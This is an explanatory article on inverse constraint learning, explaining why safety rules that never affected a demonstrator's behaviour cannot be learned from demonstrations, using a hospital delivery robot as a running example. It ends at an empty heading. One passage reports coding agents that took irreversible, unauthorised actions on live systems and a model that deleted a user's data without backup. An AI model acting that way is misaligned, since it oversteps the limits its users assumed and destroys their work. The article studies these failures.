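# Safety constraints that people know but training never tests

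## What does it mean for training never to test a constraint?

Machines often learn a job from recordings of a person doing it, and they can pick up some of the safety rules the person follows. But if a rule made no difference to anything the person did during the recording, training never tested it and the machine cannot learn it. The person still holds that rule and would expect any colleague to follow it. If the machine later encounters the situation the rule exists for, it may break the rule.

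Suppose a hospital delivery robot learns its routes by recording the trips of a porter, who carries samples, meals and linen between departments. One corridor runs past the isolation rooms, and a light above the corridor door comes on when an infectious patient is in one of them. The porter never enters the corridor while the light is on. But the light stays off during the weeks of recording, and the porter uses the corridor every day because it is the quickest way from the laboratory to the wards. The robot correctly learns that this is the quickest route. Months later the light comes on, and the robot drives through the corridor with a tray of blood samples. Its sensors were working, and the porter did nothing wrong on the recorded trips.

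The porter is the *demonstrator*, and each recorded trip is a *demonstration*, a sequence of situations with the action the porter took in each. From the demonstrations the robot derives a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The simplest method copies the porter's actions directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that small prediction errors can then cascade, and that a copied policy transfers badly to a new environment. The more ambitious method works out what the porter was trying to do. This requires a *reward function*, a numerical score of outcomes that the machine tries to make as high as possible (for example, points for each delivery, minus a little for every minute it takes). It also requires *constraints*, which are limits on what the porter or the robot may do, no matter how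 much reward breaking them would bring.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write the combined problem in a standard form:

maximise J(π, r) over policies π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ

Here J(π, r) is the expected total reward r for policy π over a task, J(π, c) is the expected total of a cost c that measures violations, and δ is the amount of violation the rule allows. If costs are never negative and δ is zero, the constraint is hard, meaning that no violation is ever allowed. A larger δ makes the constraint soft, so some violations are allowed as long as the average stays under the limit. The isolation rule is hard, so a porter who walks into the lit corridor only once a month has still broken it.

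A constraint is *active* in a situation when it rules out something the demonstrator would otherwise have done. The isolation rule is active when the light is on and a delivery is due on the far side, because it forces a detour that an observer can learn from, but it rules out nothing when the light is off. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) builds a method on this idea. If a competent demonstrator passed up an available path with a higher reward, that path must have broken some rule. Inferring hidden constraints this way is called *inverse constraint learning*, and it usually takes the reward function as given. An *untested constraint* is one that the human holds but that was never active in training, so the demonstrations would have looked the same without it.

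### Why a constraint is not a large penalty

Chou and colleagues reject treating safety rules as terms in the reward function. Their example is a self-driving car, which must avoid collisions altogether, not just lose points for them. If the isolation rule were only a reward term, the robot would lose points for entering while the light is on, but the time saved could make up for the loss.

Liu and colleagues use a small calculation to show where the two approaches differ. I adapt it here to the hospital, assuming for now that the light *did* come on during training. The short route through the corridor is worth 10 points and the detour 9, yet the porter takes the detour every time. A robot can model this as a constraint (the lit corridor is closed) or as a penalty of, say, 1.5 points for entering the corridor, which lowers the short route to 8.5. Both explanations fit every trip, but they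 can predict different routes once a lift breaks down and the detour becomes slower.

| | Short route, after the penalty | Detour | Robot that learned a constraint | Robot that learned a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | 8.5 | 9 | takes the detour | takes the detour |
| After the lift breaks down | 8.5 | 8 | takes the detour | enters the lit corridor |

The porter's detours show that the penalty is larger than 1 point, because a smaller one would not have justified a detour, but they don't show how much larger. So a robot that treats constraints as penalties can misjudge even a constraint that training tested, once obeying it means giving up more points than it did in training. The problem is worse for an untested constraint, because the demonstrations are consistent with a penalty of any size, including zero.

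### Three ways for a constraint to go untested

In the simplest case, as in the running example, the situation that would trigger the constraint never arose in training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to travel overland to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass, and she never considers lava. When the robot reaches lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless reading, the reward function turns that into an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive in. Alice wrote a reward function and the porter gave demonstrations, but the gap is the same. A reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests as one that ignored it, because she never tested the robot anywhere with lava.

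A constraint can also go untested even if its trigger appears repeatedly. Suppose the isolation light came on during ten of the recorded evenings, and each time the porter happened to be taking meal trolleys to the kitchens, in the opposite direction. The porter kept the rule without giving anything up, and a porter who had never heard of it would have walked the same way. Kim and colleagues require the expert to *saturate* the constraint, which means that some other policy would have earned more reward than the expert did. If the expert's best course was already the safe one, no such policy exists. Chou and colleagues find the same limit with robots that minimise distance. A straight path has no shorter alternative for the demonstrator to reject, so the data can't show whether there is a forbidden zone right beside it.

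This second case is easy to miss. An engineer who searches the logs will find the light on in ten of them and may well conclude that training covered the rule. A popular statistical method makes the problem worse by keeping only the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Liu and colleagues draw a map on which the expert's path bends around an obstacle in the middle. Several sets of forbidden regions explain the path equally well, but only the middle region accounts for the bend; forbidden rows along the top and bottom edges change nothing. The method therefore discards those rows, which is sensible if they are imaginary, but it would also discard them if they were a real rule that never happened to affect the path.

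The remaining possibility is that the machine cannot represent the trigger. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving car trained in a simulator that contains no ambulances or fire engines. The car's internal description of the road has no entry for "emergency vehicle", so a road with an ambulance and a road without one are the same state. The right action differs between them (pull over, or keep driving), but a policy assigns only one action to each state, so more practice in the simulator does not help. The paper calls a state a *blind spot* if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the state lumps together. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (Matheson, 2019) explains that such a car cannot distinguish an ambulance from a big white car.

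The hospital robot would be in this position if it steered by lidar, a laser sensor that measures shape and distance but not colour. Better demonstrations would not fix this. Even if the porter made a detour every time the light was on, the robot's records would show the same corridor, which the porter usually enters but sometimes avoids for no visible reason. The constraint would be active on those trips, so strictly speaking the training would test it, but the robot's data would not record what triggered it. Matheson describes how a careless learner settles such mixed evidence by majority vote, marking the situation as safe if the usual action was fine nine times out of ten.

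### Whose unknown is it?

Writers on AI safety often call such cases "unknown unknowns". Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a news briefing in 2002, but *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) notes that engineers already used it in the 1950s. The paper defines an unknown as a gap in a particular individual's knowledge. It is a known unknown if that individual is aware of the gap and an unknown unknown if not, so the phrase means little unless the writer specifies whose knowledge is meant.

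An untested constraint is unknown to the machine. The porter knows what the light means, but the robot has no knowledge of the rule, and nothing in its data or its model marks the place where a rule is missing. "Awareness" is a doubtful word for a robot, but many models attach a confidence score to their outputs, and *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses that score as a stand-in. It calls a low-confidence error a known unknown and a high-confidence error an unknown unknown. In its example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may learn to go by colour and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence, a mistake any child could correct. Low-confidence errors are easier to deal with because the score shows an engineer where to look.

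Other writers use the phrase from different points of view, which causes some confusion. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) takes the viewpoint of a developer, OpenAI, and describes failures that emerge only once the public is using a model. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data without making clear whether whole rows should go. The model supplied code that deleted whole rows, with no backup, and the user lost the data. The developer had not known about this kind of failure, although the user had known all along which cells had to be kept. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the phrase more broadly, for any new kind of failure that designers cannot specify in advance, whether or not anyone could have recognised it.

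Constraints that people know differ from dangers that nobody knows about. Suppose the delivery robot's motor disturbs a new model of infusion pump, and no one has found this out yet. The porter could not have demonstrated the precaution or described it when asked. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) distinguishes unknown unknowns, which are unknown to everyone, from "unknown knowns", which we do not know but others do. The isolation light is an unknown known. Aven separates the categories because they call for different measures, and that holds here too. If a person already has the missing knowledge, the problem is how to get it across in time, and asking the person is at least an option. Nobody can be asked about the infusion pump, so only general caution or further research can help.

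### Where the problem arises

The clearest cases come from robotics, because robots commonly learn from demonstrations and work among people who take many rules for granted. Kim and colleagues give the example of a household robot in a kitchen, which should not break the plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Its owner may easily forget to tell it this, since a human helper would not need to be told. Other rules change with circumstances, such as Liu and colleagues' example of the gap a driver leaves when merging onto a motorway. The gap can shrink in slow, dense traffic but has to grow in bad weather, and demonstrations recorded on dry days will not show the larger gap needed in the wet.

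In reinforcement learning, a machine improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a reward function. People decide what training tests when they choose the training environments. Alice's robot went wrong because she left lava out of its training environments, and the self-driving car went wrong because its simulator had no ambulances.

The newest cases involve language-model agents, programs in which a language model issues a command, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task finished. Here the user's request takes the place of the demonstration, and the constraint is whatever the user assumed but did not say. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example "Delete old documents to free up space." Almost anyone who says this means to spare current projects and files that have no backup. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ran 16 models through 205 simulated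 scenarios like this, and the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of them. A filter had kept only scenarios on which at least one leading model failed and at least one succeeded, so the figure does not estimate how often agents fail on ordinary requests. Stronger models have also come out since.

The failures also happen outside simulations. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists products from several companies, including Replit, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cursor, whose agents have taken irreversible actions beyond their proper bounds on live systems. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases where an agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, by taking steps that serve the goal but that the user never authorized. It also points out that a test which states the permitted scope in the prompt measures only whether the agent can follow written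 limits, not whether it can infer them. With language models, it is also harder to be sure that a constraint went untested in training, because the training text contains many warnings about deleted files.

Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy. Engineers can choose training tasks, or question the demonstrator, so that hidden constraints become active, for instance by sending the porter to the wards on an evening when the light is on. People can write the constraints down, or rely on what a language model has learned from human writing. A machine can treat whatever its training did not cover as possibly dangerous, and avoid it or stop. Or a person can supervise the machine indefinitely, with the power to approve, correct or halt its actions before they take effect.

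## Why can a constraint that never changes behaviour not be learned from behaviour?

In inverse constraint learning, we infer constraints from the better options someone passes up. If the porter passed up a better route, some rule must have closed it. If a constraint never makes the porter pass anything up, the recordings contain no evidence of it, so a better algorithm or more computing power cannot recover it from them.

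### From a declined shortcut to a rule

Chou and colleagues give the robot three things to begin with: the recorded routes, a model of how it can move, and a *cost function*. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the porter wants the cost of a trip, in time and effort, to be as low as possible. (It is separate from the cost c in the standard form above, which measures violations.)

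Suppose the light is on one evening and the porter takes the detour from the laboratory to the wards. The robot finds the other routes between the same two points and scores each one, with lower scores being better. The corridor route scores 5 and the detour scores 12, so at least one place on the corridor route must be off limits while the light is on. Every place on the detour must be allowed, because the porter went there. The robot divides the floor plan into cells and looks for a set of forbidden cells that contains no cell from any recorded route and at least one cell from every lower-scoring route that the porter declined.

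A long route that the porter declined is weak evidence, because any of its cells could be the forbidden one. The method therefore also alters short stretches of the recorded route. If moving a single point would have improved the trip and the porter did not move it, the new position must be forbidden.

People are not perfectly efficient, and the method can allow for this. If the porter's trips may cost up to 10% more than the best permitted route, then only declined routes that cost less than 12/1.1, or about 10.9, must break a rule. A declined route that costs 11.5 may be permitted, since the porter may not have bothered with it. So even a rule that makes the porter take a detour can leave no firm evidence if the detour adds very little to the cost.

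Later methods replace the search through cells with two learning programs. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), one program finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current guess at the constraint. The other trains a classifier to tell the situations this policy visits from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the next guess. The aim is a constraint under which the best policy makes the same trips as the expert. If the light is off in every recording, the first policy drives down the corridor just as the porter does, so the classifier has no difference to learn and the guess stays empty.

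*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) still describes the problem this way. It points out that many methods also need the machine to explore its surroundings as it learns, which is often costly or unsafe in the settings where constraints matter most.

### How much can one trip prove?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the argument in terms of probability. They assume a demonstrator who usually picks a good route but sometimes picks a worse one, with the odds falling steeply as the cost rises:

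P(route) = e^(−cost of the route) ÷ (sum of e^(−cost) over all permitted routes)

A constraint affects this formula only by removing routes from the sum, so we can calculate how much evidence each recorded trip provides about whether the constraint exists. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that there is a rule against entering the corridor while the light is on, and a 50% probability that there is no such rule. Each recorded trip changes these probabilities according to its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the trip is if the rule exists than if it does not.

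When the light is off, both hypotheses leave both routes open, so under either one the porter uses the corridor with probability e^(−5)/(e^(−5) + e^(−12)), or 99.91%. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and after a thousand such trips the robot still assigns each hypothesis a probability of 50%.

With the light on, the same delivery is very informative. If the rule exists, the detour is the only route left, so the porter always takes it. If the rule doesn't exist, the porter takes the detour on about one trip in 1,098. A single recorded detour therefore favours the rule by about 1,098 to 1, which raises the robot's confidence that the rule exists from 50% to 99.9%.

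In the third case, which is easy to miss in the logs, the light is on but the porter is heading elsewhere. The corridor now lies on the route that costs 12, and the route that costs 5 avoids it. A porter who knows the rule always takes the lower-cost route, and one who has never heard of it does so 99.91% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.0009. Ten such evenings, like those with the meal trolleys, raise the robot's probability that the porter knows the rule from 50% to 50.2%. A thousand raise it to about 71%, and reaching 99% would take roughly 5,000.

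| What the recordings contain | Likelihood ratio per trip | Robot's confidence in the rule, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Light off, porter uses the corridor | exactly 1 | 50% after any number of trips |
| Light on, corridor on the cheap route, porter takes the detour | about 1,098 | 99.9% after one trip |
| Light on, corridor on the costly route, porter takes the cheap one | about 1.0009 | 71% after 1,000 trips |

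In all three rows, each trip that respects the rule multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a porter without the rule would have taken a route it forbids. With the light off, p is zero. With the light on, p is 0.9991 when the corridor is the better route and 0.0009 when it is the worse one. The strength of the evidence therefore depends much more on how tempting the forbidden route was than on how many trips were made with the light on.

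The rule cannot be learned from the recorded trips if it closed no route that was available on any of them, even if the porter makes mistakes. It also cannot be learned if the porter never makes mistakes and the rule closed only routes worse than the one taken, because the porter would not have chosen those anyway. If the porter does make mistakes and a forbidden route was available but unattractive, each trip provides some evidence about the rule, but almost none.

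A more skilled demonstrator gives the robot clearer evidence about rules that are tempting to break, but even less about the others. In Scobee and Sastry's model, a number, β, multiplies the cost and so sets how closely the demonstrator keeps to the lowest-cost route. The figures above use β = 1. At β = 2, the porter errs less than once in a million trips, and a thousand evenings when the light is on and the corridor is on the costly route raise the robot's confidence from 50% to only 50.02%.

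The 71% is also of limited use because it assumes that there are only two hypotheses. The same thousand trips equally support every other rule that would have closed the corridor on those evenings, such as "no meal trolleys in this corridor" or "keep out after six o'clock". Suppose the robot considers ten such rules, including the one about the light, as well as the hypothesis that there is no rule, and starts by treating all eleven as equally probable. After the thousand trips, its confidence in the rule about the light has risen from 9.1% to 9.6%.

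A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the starting probability. If the robot had begun at 90%, because someone told it that hospitals often close corridors with lights, it would finish at 90%. The result applies only to evidence from behaviour, so the robot could still learn about the constraint in another way.

### The same limit in the equations of optimisation

Engineers often describe movement with continuous quantities, such as position and speed, for which there is no short list of routes to compare. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) handles this case with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem has to satisfy. For a cost c(x) and a single constraint written as g(x) ≤ 0, they are:

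- g(x) ≤ 0: the solution obeys the constraint.
- λ ≥ 0: the constraint has a *multiplier* λ, which measures how hard it pushes against the demonstrator's wish to lower the cost, and it can only push one way.
- λ · g(x) = 0: this is *complementary slackness*. Either the solution sits exactly on the limit, or the multiplier is zero.
- ∇c(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0: this is *stationarity*. Where the solution rests, the pull of the cost and the push of the constraint cancel out.

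Usually an engineer knows g and solves for x. Here the robot has seen x, knows c, and has to solve for the constraint.

Suppose the porter pushes a trolley of used linen past a row of beds, and a hygiene rule requires a distance of at least θ metres from the beds. The robot does not know θ. Pushing is easiest at 1 metre, so the porter minimises (x − 1)², where x is the distance kept in metres, subject to the constraint θ − x ≤ 0.

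If the porter walks at 1.5 metres, the slope of the cost is 2 × (1.5 − 1) = 1, so the porter could save effort by moving closer. Stationarity then requires λ = 1. Because λ is not zero, complementary slackness requires θ − 1.5 = 0, so the robot learns the rule exactly from one observation.

If the porter walks at 1 metre, the slope of the cost is zero and so is λ. Complementary slackness then holds for every value of θ, so only the first condition restricts θ, limiting it to 1 metre or less. The rule could be 90 centimetres or 20, or there could be no rule. More trips at 1 metre would not narrow the range, because each would add the same equation.

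The same happens with many constraints and long trajectories. A constraint with a zero multiplier drops out of the stationarity equation. Its unknown details then appear only in the requirement that the recorded path obeyed the constraint, which would hold equally well if the constraint did not exist. The 2020 paper says that its results depend on how informative the demonstrations are, and that the demonstrations "should interact with the constraint".

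Optimisation textbooks call a constraint active whenever the solution sits exactly on its limit, which differs slightly from the meaning used here. If θ were exactly 1, the porter would walk on the limit, but the multiplier would be zero and removing the rule would change nothing.

The two meanings also differ in the opposite case, where a constraint has a multiplier of zero but still changes the path. This case matters more for the robot. The KKT conditions test only whether a *small* change to the path would lower its cost. The porter's detour passes that test because it never touches the isolation corridor, and shifting it slightly to either side makes it no shorter. A robot that used only these conditions could therefore treat the detour as an ordinary route and miss the rule that caused it. To find the rule, the robot has to compare the detour with the quite different route through the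 corridor.

The paper proves that if a robot can show something is unsafe from locally optimal demonstrations, it could also do so from globally optimal ones, given every path that scores better on the task's objective to compare them with. In practice, nobody can list all those paths for a machine with complicated dynamics. In the paper's experiments with a simulated quadrotor, the KKT method learned more than a method that relied on sampling them.

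### How much of a tested constraint comes out

Even when a constraint is active, demonstrations reveal only part of it. Chou and colleagues treat a place as provably unsafe if every forbidden set consistent with the demonstrations includes it. They prove that if the robot moves at most a distance Δx between consecutive recorded positions, it can prove unsafe only those parts of the unsafe region within Δx of its boundary.

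To prove that a particular point is forbidden, the robot needs a declined path on which it knows every other point is allowed, because otherwise one of those could be the forbidden one. The points just before and after it on the path are therefore allowed, so it lies within one step of permitted ground. If the isolation suite is ten metres deep and the robot moves half a metre at a time, it can prove at most the outer half metre off limits. With continuous movement, the area it can prove off limits shrinks to the boundary itself.

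This is less serious than it sounds for a machine that moves through space, because the machine cannot reach the middle without landing in the shell on the way. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the part that can be proved unsafe, and depending on the cost function, that part can be arbitrarily small. In one of the paper's experiments, the method could prove nothing about the parts of an obstacle along its long straight edges, because no shorter path cuts across such an edge with only one point inside. Restrictive dynamics have a similar effect, because if a machine can get from one point to another in only one way, its demonstrator had no alternative to reject.

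The same paper gives a small example, a 5-by-5 grid of cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, each of the 25 cells could be allowed or forbidden, so there are 2^25, or about 33.6 million, possible forbidden sets. Chou and colleagues counted how many remained as demonstrations came in, first using only the fact that the visited cells are allowed, and then adding the inference about more efficient paths that the demonstrator declined.

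| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets left, using visited cells only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Sets left, adding declined cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

With copying alone (first row), eight cells remain unvisited after four demonstrations. Each could be allowed or forbidden, which leaves 2^8 = 256 possibilities. Reasoning about refusals reduces these to 3, which differ on two cells. No task has a lower-cost path that runs through just one of those cells, so the refusals show that at least one is forbidden but not which. More demonstrations would not help unless the cost function changed.

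A robot can learn more if its designers restrict the kinds of constraint it considers. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, work out when a robot can exactly recover linear constraints, whose boundary is a straight line on a floor plan or a flat surface in higher dimensions. The robot has to know how many constraints there are and when each one was binding, meaning that the demonstrator was right at its limit. If n numbers describe the state, the robot also needs n linearly independent binding states for each constraint, so that none repeats information in the others. It can then solve a system of linear equations to find the constraints. On a floor plan n is 2, so two suitable points of contact fix the line. A constraint that the porter never touched gives the robot no points and therefore no equations.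 Papadimitriou and Li call the assumptions needed for exact recovery strong, and most of their paper deals with the case where the robot does not know when a constraint was binding, "if at all".

With the right description, a robot can also apply a constraint it learned where training tested it to places where training did not. Chou and colleagues simulated a vehicle on hilly ground that slips if the slope is too steep. They had the robot look for a limit on steepness instead of a list of bad places, and it recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration. The limit applies to every hill on the map, including those the demonstration never went near. Similarly, a robot that considers rules about lit isolation lights in general could learn from one detour at one door and obey the rule at all the others. This only works if the designers chose a suitable description beforehand. The 2020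 paper proves that its method never labels a safe state unsafe or an unsafe state safe, but the proof assumes that the demonstrations are at least locally optimal and that the true constraint has exactly the form the robot is considering.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, found an ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data. Their example is a driver who steers through a forest without hitting a tree. The true constraint is the set of positions where the car has hit a tree. But a fast car two metres from a trunk can no longer avoid hitting it, so a good driver stays out of that situation too. Control engineers call the full set of states from which failure is inevitable the *backward reachable tube*. Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same whether the driver avoids only the trees or the whole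 tube. Both constraints therefore produce the same demonstrations, and an observer can't tell which one the driver had in mind. They also show that inverse constraint learning returns the tube under idealised conditions.

This causes a practical problem because the tube depends on the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile car and a sluggish one steering round a circular obstacle. The region learned for each car resembled that car's tube, which was larger for the sluggish car because it needs more room to turn. In the hospital, a porter with a heavy trolley has to start braking well before the isolation door, so a robot learning from the porter would also keep clear of the floor in front of the door. If the hospital then installed that constraint on a light robot that can stop at once, the robot would avoid floor that is safe for it. Transfer works better in the opposite direction,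 because a very agile machine's tube is hardly larger than the real obstacle, and a slower machine can plan its own margin around that.

### When the reward is also uncertain

All of this assumes that the robot knows the porter's costs. Otherwise even a detour is ambiguous, because the porter may have taken it to pass the canteen. That is why Chou and colleagues take the cost function as given. The 2020 paper instead lets the robot infer some features of the cost along with the constraint. It notes that uncertainty about the cost can only reduce what the robot can learn about the constraint, since more combinations of cost and constraint then fit the same data.

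Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the constraints and wants to find the reward. In their simplest example, an expert chooses repeatedly between two actions. The second is worth 2 points more than the first, but a rule allows the expert to choose it at most 75% of the time. Without the rule, an expert whose choices vary a little would pick it 88% of the time, so the rule holds the rate at exactly 75%. The observer can infer from this rate that the second action is worth at least about 1.1 points more, but can't tell how much more, because a gap of 2, 5 or 50 points would produce the same 75%.

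The paper's main theorem gives a formula for all the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. The formula has a term for each constraint that the expert meets with equality, and none for the others. In the example, if the rule allowed the second action 90% of the time, the expert would stay at 88%. The observer could work out the gap of 2 points, but would see the same behaviour with a limit of 95% or no limit.

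A machine that has to learn both the reward and the constraints faces two difficulties at once, because a binding constraint leaves the strength of the expert's preference uncertain and a constraint that does not bind has no effect on the behaviour the machine learns from. This can cause harm later. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under arbitrary new limits, and after small changes in how the world responds, only if it matches the expert's reward up to a constant.

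### Should silence count as permission?

The method in the 2020 paper can classify a state as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe, or unsure. For a constraint that training never tested, the answer is "unsure". When the robot reaches the lit corridor, someone has to decide whether to treat "unsure" as safe or unsafe before the robot can move.

In Scobee and Sastry's statistical method, each route that a constraint rules out makes the remaining routes more probable, including the ones the porter took. So if the robot may consider any combination of constraints, the best-fitting combination always forbids, in each situation, every action that the recordings don't show there. The robot would stay out of the lit corridor, but only because it avoids everything new. It would also treat a lift as forbidden if the porter happened never to use it.

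Scobee and Sastry call this solution trivial and discuss several ways to avoid it. Designers can limit the robot to a library of plausible constraints, or penalize it for each constraint it adds. Their own method starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit to the demonstrations, stopping when the next improvement would be smaller than a chosen threshold. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this method, and Papadimitriou and Li's algorithm also starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time. All such methods allow any behaviour that the demonstrations give no evidence against.

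They tested the method on a 9 by 9 grid where the shortest route ran from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and they forbade several things, including moving diagonally up and to the left. From 100 demonstrations, the method found other constraints but not that one. People heading right along the bottom would hardly ever move up and to the left even if it were allowed, so the method did not infer a rule from the absence of such moves.

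A lower threshold would catch more rules of this kind, but also more imaginary ones. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells, and also marked three empty cells outside the obstacle. Scobee and Sastry note that a lower threshold could have filled in the obstacle, but with more false detections. No threshold works well for a constraint that nobody was tempted to break, because adding that constraint improves the fit by the same tiny amount as adding a made-up rule.

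The opposite default is to forbid whatever the demonstrator never did, and the theorem of Qadri and colleagues in effect relies on it. Their classifier marks a state as unsafe if the expert never goes there. This is correct only because the theorem assumes that the expert eventually visits every safe state, which they acknowledge is difficult to guarantee. Demonstrations of many different tasks come closer to meeting this assumption, but Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in their own experiment to parts of the state space that about 200 tasks did not cover.

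Forbidding the unfamiliar also does not help if the robot cannot detect what is unfamiliar. A robot that steers by lidar cannot distinguish the lit corridor from the one the porter used every day, so it drives in under either default.

As a middle option, Chou and colleagues let designers add a score that favours some forbidden regions over others, such as smooth ones over scattered cells. This improved the results in their experiments, but those versions of the method no longer guarantee that a place marked as unsafe is unsafe. The designer supplies the score, as well as the library of plausible constraints and the threshold. Unless the robot can plan around its own uncertainty, the choice between permitting and forbidding depends on whether the hospital would rather risk samples arriving late because the robot avoided a harmless corridor, or the robot carrying an infection from the isolation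 rooms to the wards.

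## Can better-chosen tasks and questions bring untested constraints out?

Besides recording a porter's ordinary trips, engineers can send the porter on errands where a hidden rule would matter, or ask about trips that nobody has made. It is hard to pick the right errand or question without already knowing the rule. Several methods automate the choice, and in experiments they find rules that ordinary training misses. But each method chooses only among situations that a task designer, a simulator or a list of features supplies, so it cannot uncover a rule about a light if none of those situations includes the light.

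### Demonstrations of many tasks

The simplest change is to record the expert doing more kinds of tasks. Kim and colleagues tested what this adds, again using one program to find policies and another to revise the guessed constraint. With only one task, many constraints fit the expert's behavior equally well. The policies also commonly include some randomness, so they occasionally visit every reachable state. The second program then does best with a trivial constraint that forbids every state the expert did not visit.

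With several tasks, a single constraint has to fit them all, so it cannot penalise a place that the expert visited on any of them. Kim and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost. The goals of the ten tasks lay along the right-hand edge. On a grid of 100 cells, of which 36 were wall, the results were:

| How the constraint was learned | Real wall cells found (of 36) | Open cells wrongly marked as wall |
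|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 36 | 16 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, keeping every wall that any of them found | 36 | 33 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 36 | 0 |

The 15 false walls would have blocked more than half of the tasks. The extra tasks removed them but revealed no missing walls, because the network trained on one task had already marked all the real walls. It may have marked some of those only because the expert never went there.

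For a robot that permits whatever it has no evidence against, extra tasks would instead have to reveal missing constraints. A task can reveal a constraint only if the constraint gets in its way. Ten new errands with the light off reveal nothing about the isolation rule and could even do harm. Suppose the robot had been avoiding the corridor only because no recorded trip went through it. A new errand through the corridor with the light off would show that the corridor is allowed, and a robot that ignores the light would then enter it whether the light was on or off.

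One task can be enough if its reward gives a strong incentive to break the rule. In another of the paper's experiments, the simulated robot earned reward for moving forwards but had to keep its speed below 0.75. The method recovered that limit from a single task, though the designers had set it to look for a rule about speed.

Kim and colleagues also work out when many tasks would identify a constraint exactly. There must be as many expert policies as combinations of state and action, each expert must give up reward because of the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. A floor plan with 100 cells and four possible moves would need 400 such policies. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions strong and offer a weaker guarantee. If the training tasks are a random sample of the tasks the robot will face, and there are enough of them, the robot will on average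 break the true constraint barely more often than the experts do. But if the light is on for one errand in a thousand, the sample may well contain no such errand, and failing on every one would barely change the robot's average.

### Choosing the next demonstration

Random errands waste the porter's time if most of them go nowhere near an unknown rule. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose each errand to press against the part of the constraint that the robot knows least about. Their procedure has four steps:

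1. Find the points in the existing demonstrations where the demonstrator was right at a limit, using the KKT conditions. Fit a *Gaussian process* to them, a statistical model that gives a best estimate of the constraint at every point and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
2. Draw several plausible constraints from this model, and find the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
3. Choose a start and a goal near that point, placed so that the shortest permitted route between them should run right along the boundary there.
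4. Ask for a demonstration of that trip, add it to the data and repeat.

The third step deals with rules that training never made it tempting to break. In the earlier example of the linen trolley, a porter who prefers to keep 1 metre from the beds reveals nothing about a rule that requires 90 centimetres. A trip that starts and ends close to the beds would give the porter a reason to go nearer, and their path would begin to reveal the rule.

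Qiu and colleagues compared their method with one that picks the starts and goals of demonstrations at random. For a simulated wheeled vehicle and three obstacles of different shapes, their method correctly classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of 2,500 test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% for random choice. For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, their method classified 99.19% correctly and random choice 94.23%, so their method made about a seventh as many errors. It also did better on a real robot arm with seven joints.

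In these experiments the constraint depended only on position or on the angles of the arm's joints. The method can therefore detect uncertainty about a place but not about a circumstance. In the hospital, it would send the porter to less-travelled parts of the building regardless of whether the light was on. If the engineers added the light as another coordinate, the corridor with the light on would be far from all the data. The model's uncertainty there would then be high, and the next request might well be for a trip from the laboratory to the wards with the light on.

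### Questions about imagined trips

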